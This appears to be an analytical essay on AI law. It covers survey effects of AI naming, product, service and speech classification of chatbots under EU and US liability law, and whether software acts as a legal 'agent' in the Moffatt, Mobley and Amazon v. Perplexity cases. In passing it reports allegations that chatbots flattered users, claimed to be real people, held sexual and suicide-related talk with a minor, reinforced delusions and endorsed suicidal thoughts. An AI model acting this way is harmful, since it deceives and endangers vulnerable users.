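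Other surveys use several names for AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to study how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced AI. The survey's questions referred variously to "robots/AIs", "AI systems", "LLMs" (large language models) and "chatbots". Using several terms is a reasonable way to cover a broad subject, but if names affect answers, a difference between the answers to two questions could come partly from the terms used.

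### Do the effects survive experience with AI?

The effects found in 2021 have probably faded. The name affected ratings of familiarity most, and "artificial intelligence" is much more familiar now. People who have used AI can also draw on their own experience. This would fit with the small effects that Hou and colleagues found in 2026, although they changed the wording and not the name, so the comparison is indirect.

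*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI chatbot, meaning one that tends to flatter and agree. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the system was AI, and others saw more specific warnings. The bare "AI" notice made no detectable difference. A warning about sycophancy reduced moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations, but the warnings had limited effect on whether people accepted its advice. Participants could probably already tell that they were talking to AI, so the "AI" notice may have given them no new information, while the sycophancy warning did.

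But experience can also give a name new associations. Someone who has watched chatbots make confident mistakes may trust a "chatbot" less than someone who has never used one, and this could partly explain the preference for "algorithm" that Chacon and colleagues found. Before ChatGPT, "artificial intelligence" in a workplace scenario may have made people think of robots, while now it probably makes them think of a chatbot. The word's effect could therefore have reversed without getting smaller. Repeating the first study by Langer and colleagues with the same ten names would be a cheap way to test this.

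People who use a chatbot every day also learn little from it about the particular program that ranks job applicants or sets credit limits. A rejected applicant in Colorado who gets a short notice about such a program is in nearly the same position as a participant in 2021, with little more than the name and a sentence or two of description. If the notice calls the program a "statistical model" and she therefore assumes that the decision was fair, she may never ask for the human review that the law offers her. None of these experiments measured whether people asked for a review, but an employer could test this by randomising the wording of its notices and counting the requests.

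## Product, service or speech: chatbots and software in liability law

The name a company uses for an AI system in a notice may affect whether a rejected applicant asks for a review. When a program injures somebody, it matters more whether a court or legislature classifies the program as a product, a service or speech.

Claims over defective products fall under strict liability, while claims over services usually depend on negligence. In the United States, speech works as a defence rather than a third liability rule, because the First Amendment limits both censorship and damages claims over speech. A company that persuades a judge that a claim would punish speech can win even if its engineers did a poor job.

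### Software as a product in the EU

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. The old directive defined a product as any movable item and also counted electricity as a product. A program on a disk arguably met that definition, but the case was weaker for programs that customers download, or use through a website without having a copy. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces the 1985 law, acknowledges that new technologies had caused "legal uncertainty", above all about the meaning of "product".

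The new directive (2024/2853) expressly includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It treats AI systems as software, like operating systems and apps, and their developers as manufacturers. A payroll program with fixed rules is therefore a product, just as ChatGPT is, and nobody has to decide whether a program "infers", a question that causes much trouble under the AI Act's definition.

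The directive doesn't cover services as such, but it does cover digital services that a product needs in order to work, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, if the manufacturer controls them. It also excludes free and open-source software, unless somebody develops or supplies it commercially. A company that builds such code into a commercial product is liable for defects in the code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. A product can be commercial even if it is free of charge, so a chatbot company can't avoid liability by offering a free version.

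Under this directive, people can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for many of the complaints about chatbots. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough on their own, so an applicant who gets too low a score from a bank's credit scorecard has no claim, even though the scorecard is a product.

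Legislators also stated that information is not a product, giving the content of e-books and media files as examples. This could lead to disputes over chatbots, because a chatbot is software whose output is mostly information. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice, the user will argue that the software is defective, and the company will reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The user has the better argument, because a chatbot's answer comes from running the program, whereas an e-book contains what its author wrote. The directive also refers to software "causing damage through its execution". But the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide the question.

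A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises the test. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is hard when the relevant records are on the manufacturer's servers. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

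The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the rules into national law. It's unclear how many of the 27 countries will meet it. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so someone injured by a chatbot in a country that missed the deadline could ask the judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but could not sue the company under the directive itself.

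### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused a system's harmful output. It could have helped people whose losses fall outside the product rules, such as a rejected borrower who alleges discrimination.

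The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Critics had also called it premature so soon after the AI Act and the new product directive. Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)* predicts that the product directive will be the main standard for AI liability for the foreseeable future. The EU therefore has strict liability that covers all software, but no special liability rule for AI. This mostly helps people who are injured, but the rejected borrower has to rely on national law and discrimination law.

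### Rodgers: a risk score that was not a product

American judges mostly have to decide for themselves whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie*, the software was the Public Safety Assessment, a formula New Jersey's courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will flee or endanger the community before trial. A man allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son a few days after a court released him. She sued the foundation responsible for the formula under the state's product liability statute, which does not define "product".

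A federal appeals court ruled against her in March 2020. Judge Krause (2020), applying section 19 of the Third Restatement in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, reasoned that the foundation had not distributed the formula commercially and that the formula was neither tangible property nor "remotely" analogous to it. Krause added that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, partly because strict liability for distributing ideas "would raise serious First Amendment concerns".

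*Rodgers* is weak authority for the general claim that software isn't a product. The opinion is not binding precedent. Rodgers did not contest the finding about commercial distribution, which was enough to defeat her claim, and she barely argued about the definition. According to Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), the trial judge also pointed out that the score only informs a judge's decision on whether to release somebody. A court could accept all of this and still hold that a chatbot with paying subscribers is a product.

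### Garcia: the app's design and the ideas in it

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. For about ten months he had used Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, and had become attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing services and later licensed its model.

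The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) deals with all three categories: product, service and speech. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case, so the judge had to decide whether the claims could succeed if everything Garcia alleged was true. A footnote quotes the federal definition of AI that Trump's order later attached to "Super Intelligence", but the ruling does not depend on that definition.

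The company argued that its app was a service. The judge sorted Garcia's complaints instead of choosing one label for the whole app. Some complaints were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about the app's design. It did not check users' ages or let them report problems or exclude indecent content, and its characters imitated human habits such as stammering. The judge held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app" and not from the ideas or expressions in it.

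Courts had drawn this distinction between ideas and design in earlier cases. They refused to hold the makers of video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* strictly liable for violence the games had allegedly inspired, because the complaint was about ideas. But when a person hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, alleging that the app's design distracted drivers, a Florida court treated the app as a product, since the words on the driver's screen had nothing to do with the accident.

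The line is much harder to draw for a chatbot. Making a character stammer to seem nervous is both a design choice and a form of expression. Developers shape everything a language model writes by choosing its training data and fine-tuning it, so a plaintiff can describe almost any harmful sentence as the result of a design. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". If that were always enough, Rodgers could have won the argument about ideas by challenging the formula's weights instead of the score it produced.

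The company's other main argument was that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' output. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But she found that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that it had compared its characters to those in video games without showing that they were alike in relevant ways. She also cited Justice Barrett, who had asked in 2024 whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model is used to make the selection. The judge concluded only that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage.

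FIRE, a free-speech group, calls this analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The group's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without constitutional protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the concern that a government could, for example, order chatbots to recognise only two genders.

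A reader's interest in receiving a text doesn't obviously depend on whether a human wrote it, and that is a good reason to protect chatbot output from censorship. But it doesn't follow that the First Amendment protects the lack of an age check. A court could call the output speech and still allow claims about the chatbot's design.

Garcia's case would have continued even if the judge had treated the app as a service. The judge let her negligence claim proceed because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control, and her deceptive business practices claim proceed because the characters insisted that they were real people. The judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and removed Google's parent company from the case at Garcia's request. Treating the app as a product gave Garcia an additional and, in theory, easier route to compensation.

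No higher court will review the ruling. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other judges can follow *Garcia* but don't have to. The case also ended before anyone tested the allegations. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), notes that evidence about what Google knew, for instance, could have changed the result later in the case.

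### The chatbot suits after Garcia

Most of the later suits are against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve of them before one judge, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the suits under the official title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

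The plaintiffs' lawyers also make claims that don't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. In the *First Amended Complaint* in one of these cases, Matthew and Maria Raine, the parents of Adam Raine, accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, both as strict product liability and as negligence. The negligence claims can survive even if a judge decides that ChatGPT is a service.

Several other courts have the product question before them, or have dealt only with procedure:

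- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg while a state court hears a related case about Soelberg's killing of his mother. The order, which the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes, concerned only whether to wait for the state court.
- In May 2026 Google asked a federal court in San Jose to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide. Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" don't suit product liability, according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).
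- In Florida, OpenAI wants a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The San Jose case may show how much a plaintiff's description of the product matters. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* lists Virginia DeMarchi as the assigned judge. According to the law firm Dechert, DeMarchi dismissed product claims against YouTube and TikTok in 2025 because the parents who sued had not clearly identified the product or the defect. A complaint that "Gemini is dangerous" could fail for the same reason, while one about a specific missing safeguard has a better chance.

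The best evidence that plaintiffs can win without a court calling software a product comes from social media. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the plaintiff won on negligence because the court was unwilling to extend product liability to the platforms, and argues that California should now extend it. The defendants still lost, on facts about design that would also have been central to a product claim.

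State governments have found another way to avoid the question. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. Such a charge can apply to either a product or a service.

### One chatbot injury in three categories

Suppose a company pays a developer for access to a language model and uses it to add a chatbot to its hiking app. A subscriber sends the chatbot a photograph of a mushroom, and the chatbot replies that the mushroom is edible. He eats it and spends nine days in hospital. His medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000.

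| | Product | Service | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he must prove | A defect in the chatbot made him ill | A company's carelessness made him ill | A defect or carelessness, and that the claim does not target protected ideas |
| Main defences | No defect, adequate warning, misuse | No duty, reasonable care | The First Amendment, then any of the others |
| Who pays if he wins | The developer, the hiking company or both | Whichever company was careless | The same as for a product or a service |

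If the chatbot is a service, the developer would have a good defence if it had tested the model on thousands of mushroom photographs, found it more accurate than rival models and told the hiking company about the remaining errors. The hiking company would have a weak defence if it had ignored that warning.

If the chatbot is a product, careful testing is not in itself a defence. In a state that follows the Third Restatement, the subscriber could propose an alternative design: a chatbot that never calls a wild mushroom safe based on a photograph. He will probably succeed, because that design would cost little to build and remove little that users need. But the same evidence would help him prove negligence, so the strict rule may add little here.

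He would gain more in the EU, where he could simply argue that the chatbot lacked the safety he was entitled to expect. He could claim against the app's manufacturer and, if the model was defective, against its developer as a component manufacturer. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) quotes a lawyer who expects that some business within the EU will always be liable, which would help him if the developer is in California.

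If an American judge treats the subscriber's claim as one about speech, the subscriber may get nothing. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia sued its publisher. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The companies would say the same of a chatbot's answer. The subscriber could reply that the same court suggested that software that fails to do what it was meant to might be a product. His case would also be stronger if he complained about the missing safeguard rather than the sentence "this is edible". Speech is not a complete defence in any case. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge has let a defamation suit over Google's chatbot go ahead.

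The companies have defences that don't depend on whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech. They may cite Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, although the law is a poor fit when their own chatbot wrote the answer. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* recommends that defendants also contest duty, injury and causation. It cites a gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York law requires a physical injury. The mushroom eater has a physical injury, but many people who say that a chatbot harmed their mental health do not.

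In many states the court would also reduce his compensation to account for his own carelessness. If the app displayed a warning not to eat wild mushrooms and the jury found him 30% at fault, he would get $42,000 and bear the other $18,000 himself.

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would define any AI system, including a chatbot, as a "covered product" and let people sue its developer in federal court. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025.

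The senators' definition of an AI system covers software that makes or facilitates predictions, recommendations or decisions using machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods (whether dynamic or static)". Even the hand-written credit scorecard would qualify if a computer added up the points. So the two laws would cover many of the same programs, although the EU chose the word "software" and the senators chose "AI".

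Under the bill, a claimant could win on any of four grounds: negligent design, negligence in giving warnings, breach of an express promise about the product, or strict liability for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous". Strict liability applies even if the developer took all possible care. The bill requires proof of a reasonable alternative design for negligent design claims, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable", but does not expressly require it for strict liability. On a literal reading, a claimant would therefore have less to prove under strict liability, though courts might well apply the requirement there too.

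The bill also covers more kinds of harm than the EU's directive, including financial and reputational injury. A rejected borrower with no claim under the European rules could therefore have one in the United States if the scorecard was defective. The developer would normally pay. In the mushroom case, the court would dismiss the hiking company from the suit if the developer was also a party and able to pay, unless the hiking company had substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it. Developers and deployers could not use their terms and conditions to take away users' rights.

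PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still lists the bill as "Introduced". But Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that around the start of October 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. They were concerned about attacks by rogue AI agents as well as harm to users.

### Declaring AI a product or deciding by function

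*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, quotes Durbin's argument for the bill that companies will design safer systems if they expect lawsuits. Negligence law already gives them some incentive to do this, so a better argument for a statute is that it would make the law more certain. *Garcia* lasted fifteen months and ended without a decision that binds any other court. Companies can settle the cases they are most likely to lose, so appeals courts may hear few of them. In the meantime, whether a family has a strict liability claim may depend on which state they live in.

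Others think the courts are managing well enough. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the ruling that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a trend, from social media to chatbots, of judges looking at how a system functions and who designed it. This approach lets a judge treat a missing age check as a product defect without also making a company strictly liable for every false sentence its chatbot writes. A statute that calls the whole system a product makes it harder to separate the two, especially if it covers harm to reputation.

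The National Law Review raises a separate concern about fairness, because the bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law if the claimant sued afterwards. Congress could fix that and keep the rest of the bill. It could also narrow the definition or copy the EU's exclusions.

The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute between "product" and "service", but it could not settle the constitutional question about speech. The first dispute is easier, and it matters less now that plaintiffs routinely claim negligence as well. The senators wrote into the bill that it creates product liability "without implicating expressive speech", but a court doesn't have to accept Congress's opinion on that. Judges would still have to separate a chatbot's design from its ideas, which was the hardest part of *Garcia*.

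In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Allie Maloney argues for a statutory duty of care for chatbot companies. Such a duty could apply whether a chatbot is a product or a service, but a company could still argue that it had only published words.

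## "Agent" or "tool" in contracts, courts and statutes

Whether a chatbot is a product or a service determines which liability rule applies to its maker, but not who is responsible when a program places an order, makes a promise to a customer or rejects a job applicant.

Companies now sell many AI programs as "agents", in the computing sense of the word. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for a principal. A judge who confused the two meanings might hold a program responsible instead of the people behind it, or treat its user as an employer answerable for a disobedient employee. American commercial law has called programs "agents" since 1999, so there is some experience of the word's effects in law.

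### "Electronic agents" in US commercial law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law on electronic contracts and signatures. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. E-SIGN, a federal law from 2000, covers many of the same subjects.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an "electronic agent" as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means used independently", and a Maine bill, *LD 2557*, copies this wording. The program must start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. It doesn't have to be intelligent, so a supermarket system that orders milk whenever stock falls below 50 cartons qualifies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that the definition could also cover the latest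 AI shopping programs, which can therefore probably make binding purchases for their users.

*Minnesota Statutes, section 325L.14* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) allows two electronic agents to make a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A buyer therefore cannot argue that there was no contract because no human agreed to it.

Although UETA uses the term "electronic agent", it doesn't apply the law of agency to programs. Its official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, who is generally responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. E-SIGN similarly requires that the program's action be "legally attributable to the person to be bound". UETA's drafters anticipated programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent"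 accordingly.

The difference between a tool and a legal agent matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a shopper tells a program to buy one printer cartridge for at most $40, and it orders 11 at $38 each. If the program is her tool, she has ordered 11 cartridges and owes $418, unless the seller's return policy or the general law on mistakes helps her. If it were her legal agent, she could argue that she had authorised only one, and the seller would have to show that her own conduct had made a larger order look authorised. A human agent who exceeded instructions might have to compensate the seller, but the seller couldn't recover anything from a program, because it has no money.

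Treating the program as a tool therefore gives sellers more certainty and shoppers less protection. UETA lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This helps a shopper who types "11" instead of "1" at an automated checkout, but it doesn't clearly help one whose own program made the error.

None of these results would change if legislators replaced "electronic agent" with "automated tool" and kept the definition.

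### Air Canada and the chatbot as "a separate legal entity"

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. It linked to another page on the website, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of C$1,630.36, and the airline later refused a partial refund.

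In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are Rivers's summary, though people often attribute them to Air Canada. The airline never explained why it thought it was not liable.

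Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it. He found that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been an agent in the legal sense. A company is ordinarily liable for what a human agent tells customers in the course of the job, so an airline can't refuse to compensate someone on the grounds that a clerk gave the wrong answer. To avoid liability, Air Canada would have needed a chatbot that was a legal person and acted independently of the airline.

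Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money by doing so. Rivers found that the airline had been careless, noting that it couldn't explain why customers should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

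*Moffatt* is clear but carries limited weight. It does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company with good testing records could accept that its chatbot is part of its website and still argue that it took reasonable care. The decision prevents a company from blaming its chatbot, but does not make the company liable for every wrong answer.

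### Workday as the employers' agent

The parties in *Mobley v. Workday* dispute whether a software company is an agent, and here the label would make the company liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

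In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday argued that it was not an employer and only sold software. But Title VII and the other federal discrimination laws that Mobley relies on also cover "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's claim proceed on that basis in July 2024. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, had filed a brief supporting Mobley, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* notes.

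Lin asked what function the employers had handed over. Employers traditionally decide whom to reject, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated that decision to Workday's tools. The rejection email sent in the middle of the night suggested that no person had made the decision, as did Workday's website, which advertised that its software could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

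It made no difference to Lin that Workday screened applicants with AI instead of having people read résumés. In an older case, an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women. The court did not ask how the administrator did the calculations. Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same thing.

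She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers who use the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for deliberate discrimination. This is the best argument for Lin's reading, because Congress presumably didn't intend such a gap.

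Lin contrasted Workday with suppliers of simpler tools:

| What the employer uses | Is the supplier the employer's agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet, to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40 | No | The employer makes the decision |
| An email service, to send rejections | No | The service only delivers the decision |
| Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them | Yes | The tools reject some applicants and recommend others |

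Many programs fall between the spreadsheet and Workday's tools. A hospital might require every nurse to have a licence, and a vendor's program might automatically reject applicants without one. That vendor is probably not an agent, because Lin stressed that Workday's software was allegedly not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". The EU's AI Act similarly excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, but Lin drew her line by asking who makes the decision and didn't need a definition of AI.

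The order uses "agent" loosely in one place, where Lin wrote that the discrimination laws don't distinguish between delegating a function to "an automated agent versus a live human one". This sounds as if the software were the agent, but she concluded that Workday is the agent because of what its tools do. Only that reading makes sense of the lawsuit, since Mobley can't collect damages from software.

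Lin's test also differs from the general law of agency, in which the agent acts under the principal's control. Workday's customers allegedly did not tightly control its tools, and Lin treated this as a reason to hold Workday liable separately. "Agent" in these statutes therefore means something closer to "somebody who does part of the employer's job".

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an "employment agency", though that label sounds at least as suitable as "agent". The statutes reserve the term for businesses that find workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but she let him continue with the claim that the tools had a discriminatory effect.

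In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The 2024 order took Mobley's allegations as true, as courts must at that stage, so Workday can still try to prove that its customers make the decisions themselves.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the shopping agent

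The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose Assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and buy one. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

The dispute is about whether the Assistant visits Amazon as the user or as a separate visitor that has to identify itself. If a man asks his sister to order something from his account, Amazon may regard her as a second visitor, but nobody would regard the mouse he clicks with as one.

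Websites can usually recognise a browser by its "user-agent string", a short text the browser sends with each request. ("Agent" here covers any ordinary browser.) According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's complaint, which adds that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to get around it within 24 hours.

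The complaint also alleges that a Perplexity executive told Amazon that Comet was not "agentic", although the company's marketing presented it that way. If this is true, Perplexity rejected its own marketing term when Amazon had a rule about agents.

#### The rulings in 2026

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. District Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. On this view, access required the website's permission as well as the customer's.

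The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Perplexity argued that its customers, not the company, had accessed Amazon's servers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested instead that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and Perplexity then goes in. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report on the financial website Stockopedia.

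On 4 August the judges overturned the injunction and accepted Perplexity's account. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out their reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation. However advanced the Assistant is, it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence before the court, it was therefore the user who accessed Amazon's servers, through the user's own computer. This meant Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or a similar California law.

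The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals. It applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

Calling the Assistant a "tool" means that it did not itself access Amazon's servers, but leaves open whether the user or Perplexity did. The user gives the instruction, while Perplexity's servers send the Assistant directions on how to carry it out. To choose between them, the court looked at where the browser runs and which computer contacts Amazon. The law firm Shumaker draws the same lesson, that a system's architecture may matter more to liability than the marketing label "agentic AI". EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, likewise argued that Perplexity does not access Amazon's servers.

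This makes the ruling easy to distinguish. A shopping agent that runs entirely in its developer's data centre, and contacts Amazon from there, looks more like Tung's picture of somebody who has borrowed a key. Yet the two products could look identical to the shopper. Some legal commentators would instead ask whether the program kept to the task the user gave it, since permission to act for another person normally covers only that task. That test would treat both products alike, but judges would have to examine what the program did in each session.

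The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, compares the case with a 2007 case between Ticketmaster and RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won even though, as Goldman understands the facts, RMG's customers operated the software. Goldman thinks a provider that does enough to help its users could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the responsible party.

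#### From computer fraud to contract

Amazon asked the court to rehear the case and warned about the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents (MLex, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit continues before the district court.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. If the inconsistency concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could undermine the August ruling, which depended on those facts.

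Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

A contract can require a shopping program to identify itself even if the program is only a tool. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. The word "agent" may matter more in a contract than it did under the CFAA, because a company can write it into its terms and customers may then dispute what it covers. A browser that fills in a delivery address is probably not an "AI agent", but it's less clear whether one that also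 suggests a cheaper product and puts it in the basket is. Defining the term in the contract would avoid most of that dispute.

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable where a program could overload a website or expose customers' data, because the website's operator can't manage risks from programs it can't identify. But identification also lets a dominant shop exclude programs that compare its prices or skip its advertisements. The Ninth Circuit was concerned about this kind of harm when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Requiring programs to identify themselves, without giving websites an unlimited right to block them, would address the security concern better than either company's position, but neither the CFAA nor Amazon's terms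 provides for this.

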